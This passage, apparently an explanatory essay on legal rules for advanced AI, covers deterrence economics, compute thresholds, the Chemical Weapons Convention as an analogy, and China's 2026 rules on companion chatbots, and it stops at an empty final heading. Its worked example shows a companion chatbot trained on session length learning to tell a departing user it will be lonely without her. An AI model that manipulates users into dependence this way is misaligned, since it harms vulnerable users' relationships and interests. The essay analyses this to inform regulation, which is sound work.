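# Rational legal norms for the goals, incentives and limits of advanced AI

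## What legal rules on AI can target and what makes them rational

A legal norm for artificial intelligence is a binding rule about how people may build, supply or use AI systems. Legislators are most concerned with general-purpose systems, above all large language models, which a few companies train at great expense and sell for work as varied as drafting letters, writing software and planning experiments. The companies collect the revenue, but other people bear part of the risk. A stranger may lose savings to a fraud that a model helped to write or, in the worst case legislators have in mind, an attack or accident may kill many people. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, which is the usual economic reason for legal intervention.

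Law can act on an AI company in three ways. A *goal rule* concerns the objective for which someone builds or uses a system. A hypothetical example is a ban on trading software whose objective includes misleading other traders. An *incentive rule*, such as a duty to carry $1 billion of accident insurance, changes what safe or careless conduct costs the developer. A *restriction* forbids an activity, makes it depend on permission or lets an authority stop it. An example is a law that requires a licence to train a model above a certain size. Most real statutes mix the three. A licensing law would change little if companies weren't penalised for training without a licence, so a restriction nearly always comes with a penalty, which is an incentive rule.

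Government advice is not legally binding. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that a detailed recommendation and an enforceable duty can describe the same conduct but create different obligations. Guidance may be more detailed than a statute, but a company faces no penalty for ignoring it. This difference matters particularly in the United States, which had no comprehensive federal AI statute as of 15 August 2026, the cut-off date of their comparison. Many of the binding rules there come from state law, while the risk-management framework from NIST, the federal standards institute, remains voluntary.

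### Why a goal is hard to write into law

Goal rules are hard to word, though they seem the most direct of the three because they address what the system is for. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, break the delegation of a task to an AI system into steps. The person in charge has to work out what she wants, convey it to the system correctly, and rely on the system to turn it into the right actions, and each step can go wrong. A statute adds an earlier delegation, because the legislature must first convey its own aim to the company.

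Korinek and Balwit describe a developer who wants a résumé screener free of racial bias and therefore leaves race out of the training data. The system uses names, addresses and universities that correlate with race, and its selections are biased anyway. Korinek and Balwit present this as a developer's mistake about his own design, but a legislature could make the same mistake, since a statute that forbade the use of race as an input would allow this screener.

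In their other example, a social network builds a recommendation model to maximise user engagement. The model succeeds and political polarisation rises sharply, but the developer carries on. Korinek and Balwit call the résumé case a failure of *direct alignment*, because the system did not serve its operator's goals, and the engagement case a failure of *social alignment*, because the system served its operator at everyone else's expense. Better engineering may fix the résumé screener, but it will not fix the recommender, which already works as its owner intended. Law or some other outside pressure has to address that conflict between owner and public.

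A legislature might set a measurable target, such as requiring every model to refuse a published list of 500 dangerous questions. Developers can train their models to refuse all 500, but the models may still answer a question that is worded differently. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people have a reason to aim at it. Keeping the questions secret helps for a while, but it leaves developers less sure of what the law requires.

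General-purpose models are hard to regulate by purpose. Product law often relies on a system's *intended purpose*, the use its provider states in documents and marketing. This works for a lift or a tumour scanner, but a language model marketed as a helpful assistant has no single purpose. The same model may correct a schoolchild's essay in one conversation and explain a laboratory technique in the next. Lawmakers can apply the goal rule to a product built on the model, such as a hiring tool, because that product does have a purpose, or they can list purposes that nobody may pursue with any model. Both approaches leave the underlying model largely outside the rule.

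A legal rule about an AI system's goals also requires a way to prove what those goals are. Korinek and Balwit treat a system as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, and they note that an observer can infer actions from goals and goals from actions. A court would have to do the same. It could look at the developer's design documents, the score that training rewarded, or what the system did in use, but these sources may point to different goals. The design documents are the easiest to obtain, but they are also the easiest for a developer to write with a court in mind.

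### Computation as a stand-in for capability

If a model's purpose is too open-ended to regulate, a legislature can instead regulate any model capable enough to do serious damage. Such models are usually called *frontier models*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute and nobody can measure it before the model exists, so legislators have turned to a *compute threshold*, which imposes legal duties once training a model uses more than a stated number of arithmetic operations, commonly 10^25 or 10^26.

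Engineers estimate the number of operations used to train a standard language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, so only a law with the lower threshold would cover it.

A threshold based on training computation is practical because a company can calculate the amount before training begins, and an outsider can roughly check it against the chips, electricity and money used. More computation has also generally produced more capable models. Training on this scale is expensive, so the threshold excludes university groups and small firms without a separate exemption.

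Training computation is a crude measure of danger, and it gets cruder as developers learn to obtain more from the same amount. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours of chip time for the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a generous assumption, the total would be about 4 × 10^24, less than half of the lower threshold. A month later, the company's R1 model showed how much reasoning ability further training could add after the main phase. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of capable models as methods improve. It may also cover some very large models that pose little danger.

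### Rules, standards and the timing of control

A compute threshold is an extreme case of a precise rule, whose content is settled before anyone acts. "Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic misuse" is an open standard, and a company subject to it learns its exact content only when a court or agency judges what the company did. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between rules and standards as largely a question of who pays for working out the content, and when. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more afterwards because each company must interpret them before it acts and each adjudicator must apply them to past conduct.

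It therefore matters how often people will apply the law. Suppose a regulator spends $5 million on research for a precise testing rule that companies can then apply at almost no cost, while a standard costs almost nothing to write but requires $200,000 of legal and technical advice each time it is used. The rule becomes cheaper after 25 uses. There are few frontier developers, which favours standards. The technology also changes quickly, so a regulator may have to pay for new research before the savings from the rule have covered the original cost.

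However, Kaplow argues that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to reflect it than to reflect a standard whose content courts settle only later. When harms are small and frequent, companies can learn what a standard means from the first few judgments, but this is a poor way to learn about a harm that society hopes will never happen. Kaplow also distinguishes whether a law's content is set in advance from how detailed the law is. A rule can be one line or two hundred pages long. A simple rule covers some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct, partly because of how much detail its drafters were willing to write.

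A government must also choose when to intervene. It can control conduct before any harm occurs, through licences, compulsory tests and inspections, or it can wait and make the responsible party pay afterwards. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine which approach is better: differences in knowledge about the risk, the possibility that the responsible party cannot pay in full, the chance that nobody sues, and administrative costs.

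Differences in what companies and regulators know mostly favour liability over regulation. A regulator who prescribes precautions must know what they cost and how well they work, whereas a company that expects to pay for the harm will weigh those things itself. Frontier developers know far more than any agency about how they trained a model and what their internal tests found. But governments may have better information about weapons programmes and hostile groups, and so about who might misuse a model and how.

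Controlling AI before it causes harm has two advantages over relying on liability afterwards: a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, and the developer might escape being sued. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the example of people who breathe an odourless, invisible carcinogen and never learn that anyone has harmed them. Victims of a computer attack may know they have suffered a loss but be unable to show which model wrote the malicious code, or whether any model did.

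Liability saves administrative costs if harm is rare, because courts spend money on it only when harm occurs, while an inspectorate costs money every year. But Shavell notes that regulators can sometimes detect breaches easily or check at random. An agency overseeing only a handful of frontier developers would also not have to be large.

Together, these factors suggest treating different harms from the same model differently. An error in a customer's accounts has an identifiable victim and causes a loss the developer can afford, so liability suits it well. Mass-casualty risks look more like the hazards to health and the environment that Shavell's 1983 paper singles out for direct constraint. The law can also combine liability with regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) considers a regulator who knows too little about the risk and an injurer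 who may escape suit or be unable to pay in full. In that model, neither tool alone reduces risk to the right level, and using both generally works better than using either one.

### What it takes to make compliance pay

Both tools depend on whether the developer expects to suffer for disobeying. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker argued that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Becker meant this analysis, now the standard one, to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as much as burglary, and it applies fairly easily to companies.

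For a company that cares only about expected money, the analysis reduces to one line. Let *g* be the gain from breaking the rule, *p* the probability of punishment and *f* the fine. Breaking the rule is worth *g* − *p* × *f* to the company, so the law deters it only if

*p* × *f* > *g*.

Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a developer $50 million and that the authorities detect and punish one such omission in five. To deter the omission, the fine must exceed $50 million ÷ 0.2, or $250 million. If detection falls to 2 per cent, the fine must exceed $2.5 billion. A statute that caps the fine at $1 million, with a one-in-five chance of punishment, deters only omissions that save less than $200,000.

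The money saved on testing may be the smaller part of *g*. A company that skips two months of testing also reaches the market two months earlier, and in a race with rivals that lead could be worth more than the testing budget. Regulators will find the value of the lead hard to estimate, and if they base a fine only on the visible saving, it will tend to be too low.

In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection, but practice may differ. Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than changing the punishment does, and adds that none of the prominent theories explained it. Raising the chance of detection also costs more than raising the fine, because it takes inspectors, investigators and courts, whereas a legislature can raise a fine by amending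 a number. Becker therefore asks how many offences a society should leave unpunished, and concludes that the number is rarely zero.

One basic question in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) is how far the penalty should rise when authorities catch only some violators. The answer depends largely on the aim. A fine just above $250 million makes the expected penalty exceed what the developer in the example saves. If skipping the test adds $80 million of expected harm to the public, a fine of $80 million ÷ 0.2, or $400 million, makes any developer bear the full expected harm, so only one with more than $80 million to gain would still skip it. This works only where the developer can pay and the authorities know the detection rate. Where authorities cannot rely on fines, Shavell points to criminal liability, since a person with little money to lose may still fear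 prison.

### Four tests of a rational norm

A legal norm is "rational" here if it serves its purpose with acceptable drawbacks, given how people will respond to it. The literature on deterrence and liability provides most of what we need to judge this. The rest comes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whose *The Morality of Law* (1964) sets out eight conditions that laws must meet to guide conduct. They must be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must apply them as announced.

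**The norm addresses a stated harm.** In Becker's model, the case for outlawing an activity rests on its net damage, which is the harm to others minus the gain to the offender. A legislature that cannot say what harm it has in mind therefore cannot tell whether the activity deserves a penalty. The harm has to be specific enough for drafters, companies and courts to use, such as "assistance to a person who is making a biological weapon" rather than "unsafe AI". A specific statement also gives a later legislature a basis for repeal if the danger turns out to be smaller than it looked.

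**Developers should be able to comply with a rule, and others should be able to check that they have.** Fuller requires that laws be possible to obey. A law under which no model may ever produce a harmful answer fails this condition, because no developer knows how to guarantee that. He also requires that laws be stable, which is difficult for a technology that may require new thresholds every year or two. A sensible drafter will probably put the duty in the statute and let an agency set the threshold. The case for checking comes from economics, where Shavell observes that a court cannot include in its standard of care a precaution it cannot observe. Without an agreed way to detect good values, a duty to give them to a model would have this problem even if every developer sincerely tried to comply.

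**It prevents more expected harm than it costs.** Shavell writes the social aim as minimising *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on care, *h* is the harm from an accident and *p*(*x*) is the probability of the accident (not the probability of punishment discussed above), which falls as spending rises. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, so the expected loss is $100 million. Tests that cost $30 million and halve the chance bring the total to $80 million, so a duty to test is worth having. A stricter regime that costs $90 million and cuts the chance to 0.2 per cent brings the total to $110 million, which is worse than no rule. A full account would add the cost of enforcement and the value of any useful work the rule delays.

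**Compliance is the developer's best choice.** This deterrence condition is separate from the comparison of costs and harms. The $30 million tests are good for society, but a developer with a one in five chance of being punished will do better by skipping them unless the fine exceeds $150 million. Some companies obey out of conviction or to protect their reputation, but a norm that relies on this puts them at a disadvantage against rivals that cut corners, and the pressure to do the same grows with every sale they lose.

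### When nobody knows the probabilities

The weak point in this analysis is *p*(*x*). Aircraft engineers can estimate the chance of a failure from decades of records, but nobody has such records for catastrophes from advanced AI, and the 1 per cent in the example above is invented. If the true figure is 0.01 per cent and the tests still halve it, they prevent only $500,000 of expected harm at a cost of $30 million, and the rule is no longer worthwhile. Informed people can disagree about the probability by a factor of 100 or more. The objection is therefore that cost-benefit analysis in this field produces results that look more exact than the guesses behind them.

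Advocates of precaution reply that ignorance is no reason to wait. Governments adopted a moderate version of this principle in the Rio Declaration, at the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. Under that version, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Under a stronger version, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule favours restrictions on a technology that might do irreversible damage, without requiring any estimate of probability.

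Neither version solves the problem. The moderate one requires cost-effective measures, and judging cost-effectiveness takes at least a rough idea of how much risk a measure removes. The strong one depends on which worst cases people choose to list. A ban has bad outcomes too, such as a treatment that arrives years late or a less careful developer abroad who takes the lead, and if these are described as bad enough, the rule can count against the ban.

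A more modest procedure is to ask how much a rule would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. If a safety regime costs $100 million a year and the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the regime is worthwhile if it lowers the annual chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. People who cannot agree on the probability of catastrophe may still agree on whether the regime would lower it by that much. Nuclear regulators, who have far more operating experience to draw on, have gone further and adopted numerical risk targets. For AI, using the break-even figure still requires judging how much a given test or licence reduces the risk, and there is little evidence on this. The figure does at least help separate inexpensive measures, which a small reduction in risk can justify, from prohibitions that give up large benefits and so need a stronger case.

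## How the Chemical Weapons Convention bans by purpose

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 193 states have renounced chemical weapons. States began signing it in January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997. Its drafters had a problem much like that of a legislature trying to regulate general-purpose AI. They could not simply ban toxic chemicals, because industry uses many of them in enormous quantities, and often only the owner's intent distinguishes a raw material from a weapon. They wrote a goal rule and added declarations and inspections to support it.

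### The general purpose criterion

Lawyers call the central rule the *general purpose criterion*, a phrase the treaty does not use. The rule comes from the definition of a chemical weapon in Article II. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), publishes the definition in full.

A lawyer applying the definition starts with the substance. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, regardless of how anyone made it. Precursors, the ingredients of toxic chemicals, count as well. This covers a great many ordinary industrial products, and all of them are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The lawyer must therefore ask what the holder wants the chemical for. The treaty allows four kinds of purpose:

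- peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that have nothing to do with chemical weapons and do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

Finally, the types and quantities of the chemical must fit the purpose. Suppose a government claims it keeps 300 tonnes of the nerve agent sarin for testing gas masks. Testing masks is a permitted purpose but does not require 300 tonnes, so the sarin is a chemical weapon even if the government is sincere.

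Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the legal status of a substance can depend on its use. Police may fire tear gas at rioters, but tear gas is a chemical weapon when soldiers use it as a method of warfare, as the OPCW explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* The Convention lists the permitted purposes and prohibits all others, so nobody can escape the ban by inventing a new hostile use. The ban depends on the holder's real intention, whereas the EU's AI Act relies on a stated "intended purpose".

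### Turning an intention into quantities

Inspectors cannot observe intent, but they can weigh chemicals, read purchase records and take samples. The treaty therefore lists chemicals in three schedules, grouped by the danger they pose and the extent of their legitimate use. The schedules determine what governments and companies must report and which sites inspectors routinely visit. They "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*. The thresholds below come from the treaty and the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025).

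| Group | Legitimate use | Example | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Sarin | All production, except laboratories making under 100 g a year for research or medicine | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2, most toxic chemicals | Limited | Amiton | Above 100 kg a year | Above 1 tonne a year |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Limited | Thiodiglycol | Above 1 tonne a year | Above 10 tonnes a year |
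| Schedule 3 | Large-scale | Phosgene | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |

A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most production must take place at a single small facility where no reaction vessel holds more than 100 litres. An inspector can check the size of a vessel in minutes, and a plant that small would struggle to supply an army. A few other approved facilities may make up to 10 kilograms a year each. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires inspectors at these facilities to check that the amounts are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose".

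The treaty binds states, so each state needs its own laws to bind companies. In Britain, a company commits an offence if it fails, without a reasonable excuse, to return its declaration, or if it knowingly gives false information. Inspectors start from the company's own figures, so the whole system relies on this incentive to file honest declarations.

According to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the OPCW gives a Schedule 2 site at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection and usually sends two to four inspectors, who may stay for up to 96 hours. They tour the plant, compare its records with its declaration and sometimes take samples. They check whether the declared figures are right, whether the plant is secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals and whether anyone is diverting material to a prohibited use. Inspectors have visited each Schedule 2 site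 in Britain every three or four years on average.

Inspectors may also visit plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of organic chemicals that are not on any schedule. They inspect these plants because of what the equipment could produce, even if a plant has only ever made harmless products.

### Thiodiglycol in an ink factory

Thiodiglycol is a solvent in some inks. It is also a precursor of sulfur mustard, the blister agent known as mustard gas, as the OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) illustrates. If a British ink manufacturer uses 14 tonnes of it in a year, the company must file a declaration because it has used more than one tonne, and it may be inspected because it has used more than ten.

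On the declaration form, the company reports why it used the chemical, how much it imported, exported, sold and threw away, and whether it *processed* or *consumed* the chemical. Under the treaty, processing is a physical operation, such as mixing thiodiglycol into ink, while consumption turns one chemical into another, as in making mustard gas from thiodiglycol.

Inspectors can then compare the purchases with the company's recipes, sales and stock. If the ink accounts for nine tonnes and one tonne is still in the warehouse, four tonnes are missing. The inspectors can ask about the gap without knowing what anybody intended, and the company has to explain it. The cause may be a spill or a bookkeeping error, so the gap does not prove a weapons programme.

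A factory that uses 800 kilograms does not have to file the full declaration, although the British authorities still collect basic figures from smaller users for a national total. The prohibition itself has no threshold, so those 800 kilograms are already a chemical weapon if their owner intends to make mustard gas with them.

### Novichok and the limits of a list

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. Schedule 1 did not include these agents. The OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) still showed only eight entries for toxic chemicals in that schedule, from sarin and its relatives to ricin. If the treaty had banned only listed substances, a state could have made Novichok agents without breaking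 it. Under the general purpose criterion, any Novichok agent made to kill people was already a chemical weapon.

The member states added the Novichok agents to the treaty's schedules in 2019. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), this was the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect, and it added three families of chemicals and one single chemical. An OPCW (2020) note confirms that the existing declaration rules for Schedule 1 facilities apply to the new entries. Before the change, a small laboratory that made a Novichok agent for murder was already breaking the ban, because the purpose criterion had covered such agents since 1997, but its government had no routine duty to declare it.

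### What the treaty has and has not achieved

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, which were also the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that member states had declared. The treaty allowed ten years, with one possible extension to April 2012, so the work finished 11 years late. This was still impressive disarmament, but it is weak evidence that the general purpose criterion works, since nobody disputed that shells filled with nerve agent were weapons.

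The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a purpose test can fail without inspections. In force since 1975, it has a similar purpose test but no formal system of verification. The Soviet Union belonged to the treaty but secretly ran Biopreparat, a weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*. Western governments learned how large the programme was from defectors in 1989 and 1992. Inspections may not explain the whole difference between the two treaties' records, because the Chemical Weapons Convention began after the Cold War, when states had less reason to cheat.

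Syria joined the convention in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons, and nobody stopped it even though inspectors found the violations. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights and privileges in April 2021, but it has few other means of enforcement and depends on the UN Security Council in serious cases. Russia used its veto there to protect Syria, as Wasil and colleagues note. In terms of Becker's model, the chance of detection was high but the chance of punishment remained low.

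The treaty's strongest power, the *challenge inspection*, may never have been used. Any member state can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member state, declared or not, with 12 hours' notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection. According to the UK government guide, no state had ever requested one, although several had held practice exercises. Wasil and colleagues nevertheless credit this power with a crucial role in the treaty's effectiveness. It may deter cheating without being used, but there is no record that could show this. A government may also hesitate to request an inspection because doing so is a public accusation that could turn out to be wrong.

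### Computing power as a precursor

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes regulating AI on the same pattern, with a worldwide system for stopping very large training runs. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. The paper treats computing power as the equivalent of a chemical precursor, because a developer needs thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, just as a state needs precursors to make nerve agents. Governments would keep a register of chips, declare their data centres and accept challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The paper argues that controlling access to computing power may be the most practical way to limit what AI systems can do.

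The comparison is reasonable for counting, because chips are physical goods and few companies can make the most advanced ones. But four tonnes missing from the ink factory are evidence about purpose, while a training run of 10^26 operations is evidence only that someone is building a capable model. The developer may hope to design medicines or to break into computers, and the run would use the same amount of electricity either way. Al Ramiah and colleagues would stop any run above the threshold regardless of its purpose, as would some proposed treaties on superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention could ban weapons without closing chemical factories because it has a purpose test, which these proposals lack.

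It is also hard to say which schedule a frontier model would belong to. The one-tonne cap on Schedule 1 chemicals costs the economy very little because they have almost no legitimate use. Chemicals with large commercial markets go in Schedule 3, where the treaty relies on declarations and occasional visits. A frontier model has a large commercial market, like a Schedule 3 chemical, but the people who fear it most think it could be as dangerous as anything in Schedule 1. A strict cap would therefore be expensive, but the lighter Schedule 3 checks might miss the danger.

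Inspectors also lose their main method with AI, which is to compare what came in with what went out. Thiodiglycol that has been made into ink is no longer available for mustard gas, but harmless work does not use up a model, and a copy can help with a computer attack at the same time. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Training does not use up chips either, so a regulator would have to keep watching them after delivery.

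Making a tonne of mustard gas always takes the same minimum amount of precursor, whereas a compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that experts regularly revise the threshold, but the Convention's member states took 22 years to make the first change to their schedules of controlled chemicals.

Others who draw on the treaty are more cautious. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds useful precedents in OPCW inspections but warns that each such analogy has "significant limitations". It also cites a study by Vermeer, who compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and found no perfect model. Wasil and colleagues mostly take lessons about institutions. They think an AI agreement would need strong inspection powers and expert staff, and could attract members by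 sharing useful applications, much as the OPCW helps its members with peaceful chemistry. They also warn that inspections can expose secrets. This problem may be worse for AI, because an inspector could copy a model's parameters, which are the product itself.

The general purpose criterion works better for people who use AI than for general-purpose models. Someone who trains a model further on data about nerve agents, removes its safeguards and then orders precursors leaves plenty of evidence of intent. The specialised model is also evidence, because its type does not fit an innocent purpose. The law already covers this conduct for chemical weapons. The convention forbids states from developing such weapons by any method, so a government that used a language model to design a new nerve agent for war would be in breach even if the agent was not on any of the convention's schedules.

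## China's limits on what AI services may be designed to do

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. These algorithms choose the next video in a feed, rank search results and suggest products to shoppers. Article 8 forbids providers to set up models that induce users to become addicted or to spend excessively. This is a rule about goals, similar to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a chemical is legal or illegal depending on what its owner wants it for. But Article 8 is loosely worded, since a model can induce addiction without anyone intending it to.

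Officials can check the other duties in the 2022 rules more easily. As Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) explain in *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations*, a provider must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. If an algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also register it and assess its security.

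China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "socialist core values", keep their models from inciting people to overthrow the state, and take steps against discrimination. A company must train or filter its model to comply, so the state in effect supplies part of the model's objective. But a chatbot can follow these content rules and still make a lonely person dependent on it. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, China's earlier rules gave only limited guidance on chatbots that imitate people.

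### Which chatbots the 2026 rules cover

On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued rules on "human-like interaction services". The rules took effect on 15 July. *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm City-Yuwa, is a complete Japanese translation of the rules. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through their articles in English.

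The Measures apply to services that offer the public in mainland China ongoing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt if they involve no such interaction. A maths tutor may therefore lose its exemption if it also acts as the pupil's close friend. Latham & Watkins think the rules don't cover companies' internal tools and probably don't cover foreign providers.

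The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) had published a broader draft for public comment on 27 December. It had no list of exemptions and did not require the emotional interaction to be ongoing, so it might have covered almost any chatbot with a warm manner. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned that the draft could add significant compliance burdens.

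### The forbidden goals

Under Article 10 of the final Measures, a provider may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. The draft listed the same three aims, but the drafters changed "design goals" to "service goals". They also changed the list of stages at which a provider must ensure safety, so that it now starts with deployment instead of design.

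The new wording clearly covers a company that launches a harmless chatbot and later retunes it to make users dependent. It may give officials less reason to examine what the designers intended before launch, although Article 9 still requires providers to audit their algorithms and conduct ethics reviews. Separate rules on AI ethics, also issued in 2026, add an expert review for some systems that strongly affect people's emotions. In *The Main Regulatory Thread and Compliance Boundaries of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) think that companion AI will probably need this expert review. They advise companies to start the ethics review during product design.

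Article 8 deals with conduct. It forbids a service to pander to users so much that it induces dependence and damages their real relationships, or to manipulate them into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Both bans involve harm to the user, whereas a breach of Article 10 requires only the aim, so officials could in principle act against a service built to create dependence before it had harmed anyone. Duan and colleagues read the Measures as aimed at manipulation by algorithm, not at emotional expression or a human-like character as such.

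### Duties on dependence, minors and emergencies

Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the service must repeat this prominently, for example in a pop-up window. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user to watch the time. The draft would have required a reminder to take a break. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there.

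The draft would have allowed emotional companionship for minors with a guardian's consent, but the final Measures ban providers from offering minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, even if the parents agree. Providers need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must also try to identify minors and switch them to a mode that has time limits and lets parents block particular characters and limit spending.

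For older users, by contrast, the final text is less strict than the draft. The draft would have banned services that imitate an elderly user's relatives, but the final text requires only safety warnings, guidance and timely help. The government also encourages companionship services for the elderly, so a ban might have removed a product it wants companies to develop.

The provider's duty in an emergency depends on how serious the danger is. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must try to calm her and encourage her to seek help. If she clearly shows that she may harm herself, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also have required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. This would have been expensive for a service with millions of users, but without it such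 a user may have only the chatbot to talk to until her guardian or emergency contact answers.

These duties require companies to monitor intimate conversations closely, because a provider can't recognise a suicidal user without analysing what users write. The Measures also require companies to protect privacy while doing so, and to obtain separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information from the chats. But users who know their messages are analysed may be less willing to confide in the service.

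### Assessments and penalties

A provider must send a security assessment to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a human-like service, adds related functions or uses new technology that significantly changes the service. It must also send one when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or may threaten national security or the public interest. The assessment covers training data, emergency procedures, complaints, and users' ages and time spent on the service. The regulator reviews the assessments every year and can inspect a provider's premises if it finds that the provider has not done a required assessment. App stores must check that providers have completed their assessments and filings, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

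If another law sets a penalty for a breach, officials apply that law. Otherwise they can issue a warning, order corrections and require the provider to stop registering new users. For a serious breach, or a refusal to correct one, they order the service to stop and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the breach has harmed someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000). The draft had no fines of its own.

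Even the highest of these fines is trivial for a large company. If the chance of punishment were one in five, it would deter only breaches worth less than 40,000 yuan (about $6,000) to the company. The power to suspend the service is a much stronger deterrent, because a popular app could lose its revenue and users. A company with many products also has to deal with the same regulator about all of them.

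### How officials could prove what a chatbot is for

The Measures do not define "service goal" or explain how to prove one. Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot trained by reinforcement learning. The chatbot tries different replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score is the length of the session in minutes. A user tells the chatbot that she should go and meet her friends.

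If the chatbot wishes her a good evening, the session ends after 20 minutes. It could instead reply that it will be lonely without her. Suppose 40 per cent of users who get this second reply stay for another 30 minutes. The average session with that reply is then 20 + 0.4 × 30, or 32 minutes, so training favours it even though nobody at the company has told the chatbot to make users dependent.

Adding user ratings to the score may not change the result. Suppose users give the friendly goodbye 4.6 out of 5 and the clinging reply 4.2, and the company counts each rating point as ten minutes. The goodbye scores 20 + 46 = 66, and the clinging reply scores 32 + 42 = 74. The goodbye scores higher only if a rating point counts for more than 30 minutes. An official would therefore need to see the weights as well as the list of things the company rewards.

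This scoring formula is the training objective, and it shows that the company wanted long sessions. The company could reply that people also spend a long time on things that are good for them, such as a language course. Product metrics are the next evidence to check. The company's reply becomes harder to believe if managers judge each new version by how few users say goodbye, or pay bonuses based on the time users spend in the app.

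Internal documents may show what the company knew. If a memo reported that the clinging reply makes users cancel plans with friends, and the company then released that version, the memo would be strong evidence. But employees who expect an inspection may avoid writing such a memo.

Effects are harder for a company to disguise, but they can be misleading. Lonely people are more likely to use a companion chatbot, so its heaviest users might have few friends even if it did them no harm. To help check for this, the company could run a controlled trial in which it randomly gave some users a version trained on session length and others a version trained only on ratings, then compared how often each group saw friends or tried and failed to stop using the app. Software companies run such trials routinely, and an inspector could ask for the results.

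Even with all this evidence, officials would have to decide what counts as a goal, because the Measures leave that choice to them. If the rule applies only when a company wants its users to become dependent, the company will nearly always escape it, because it wants subscription revenue, and dependence is only a means or a by-product. If it is enough that the company knew its training method caused dependence and kept using it, the rule becomes much easier to enforce, but it might also reach services that people use heavily because they enjoy them.

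In this example, the duty to let users leave would be easier to enforce. If the user's message counts as a request to end the session, the chatbot's plea breaches that duty, and an inspector can see the breach in the conversation log without examining the chatbot's training.

### What companies changed

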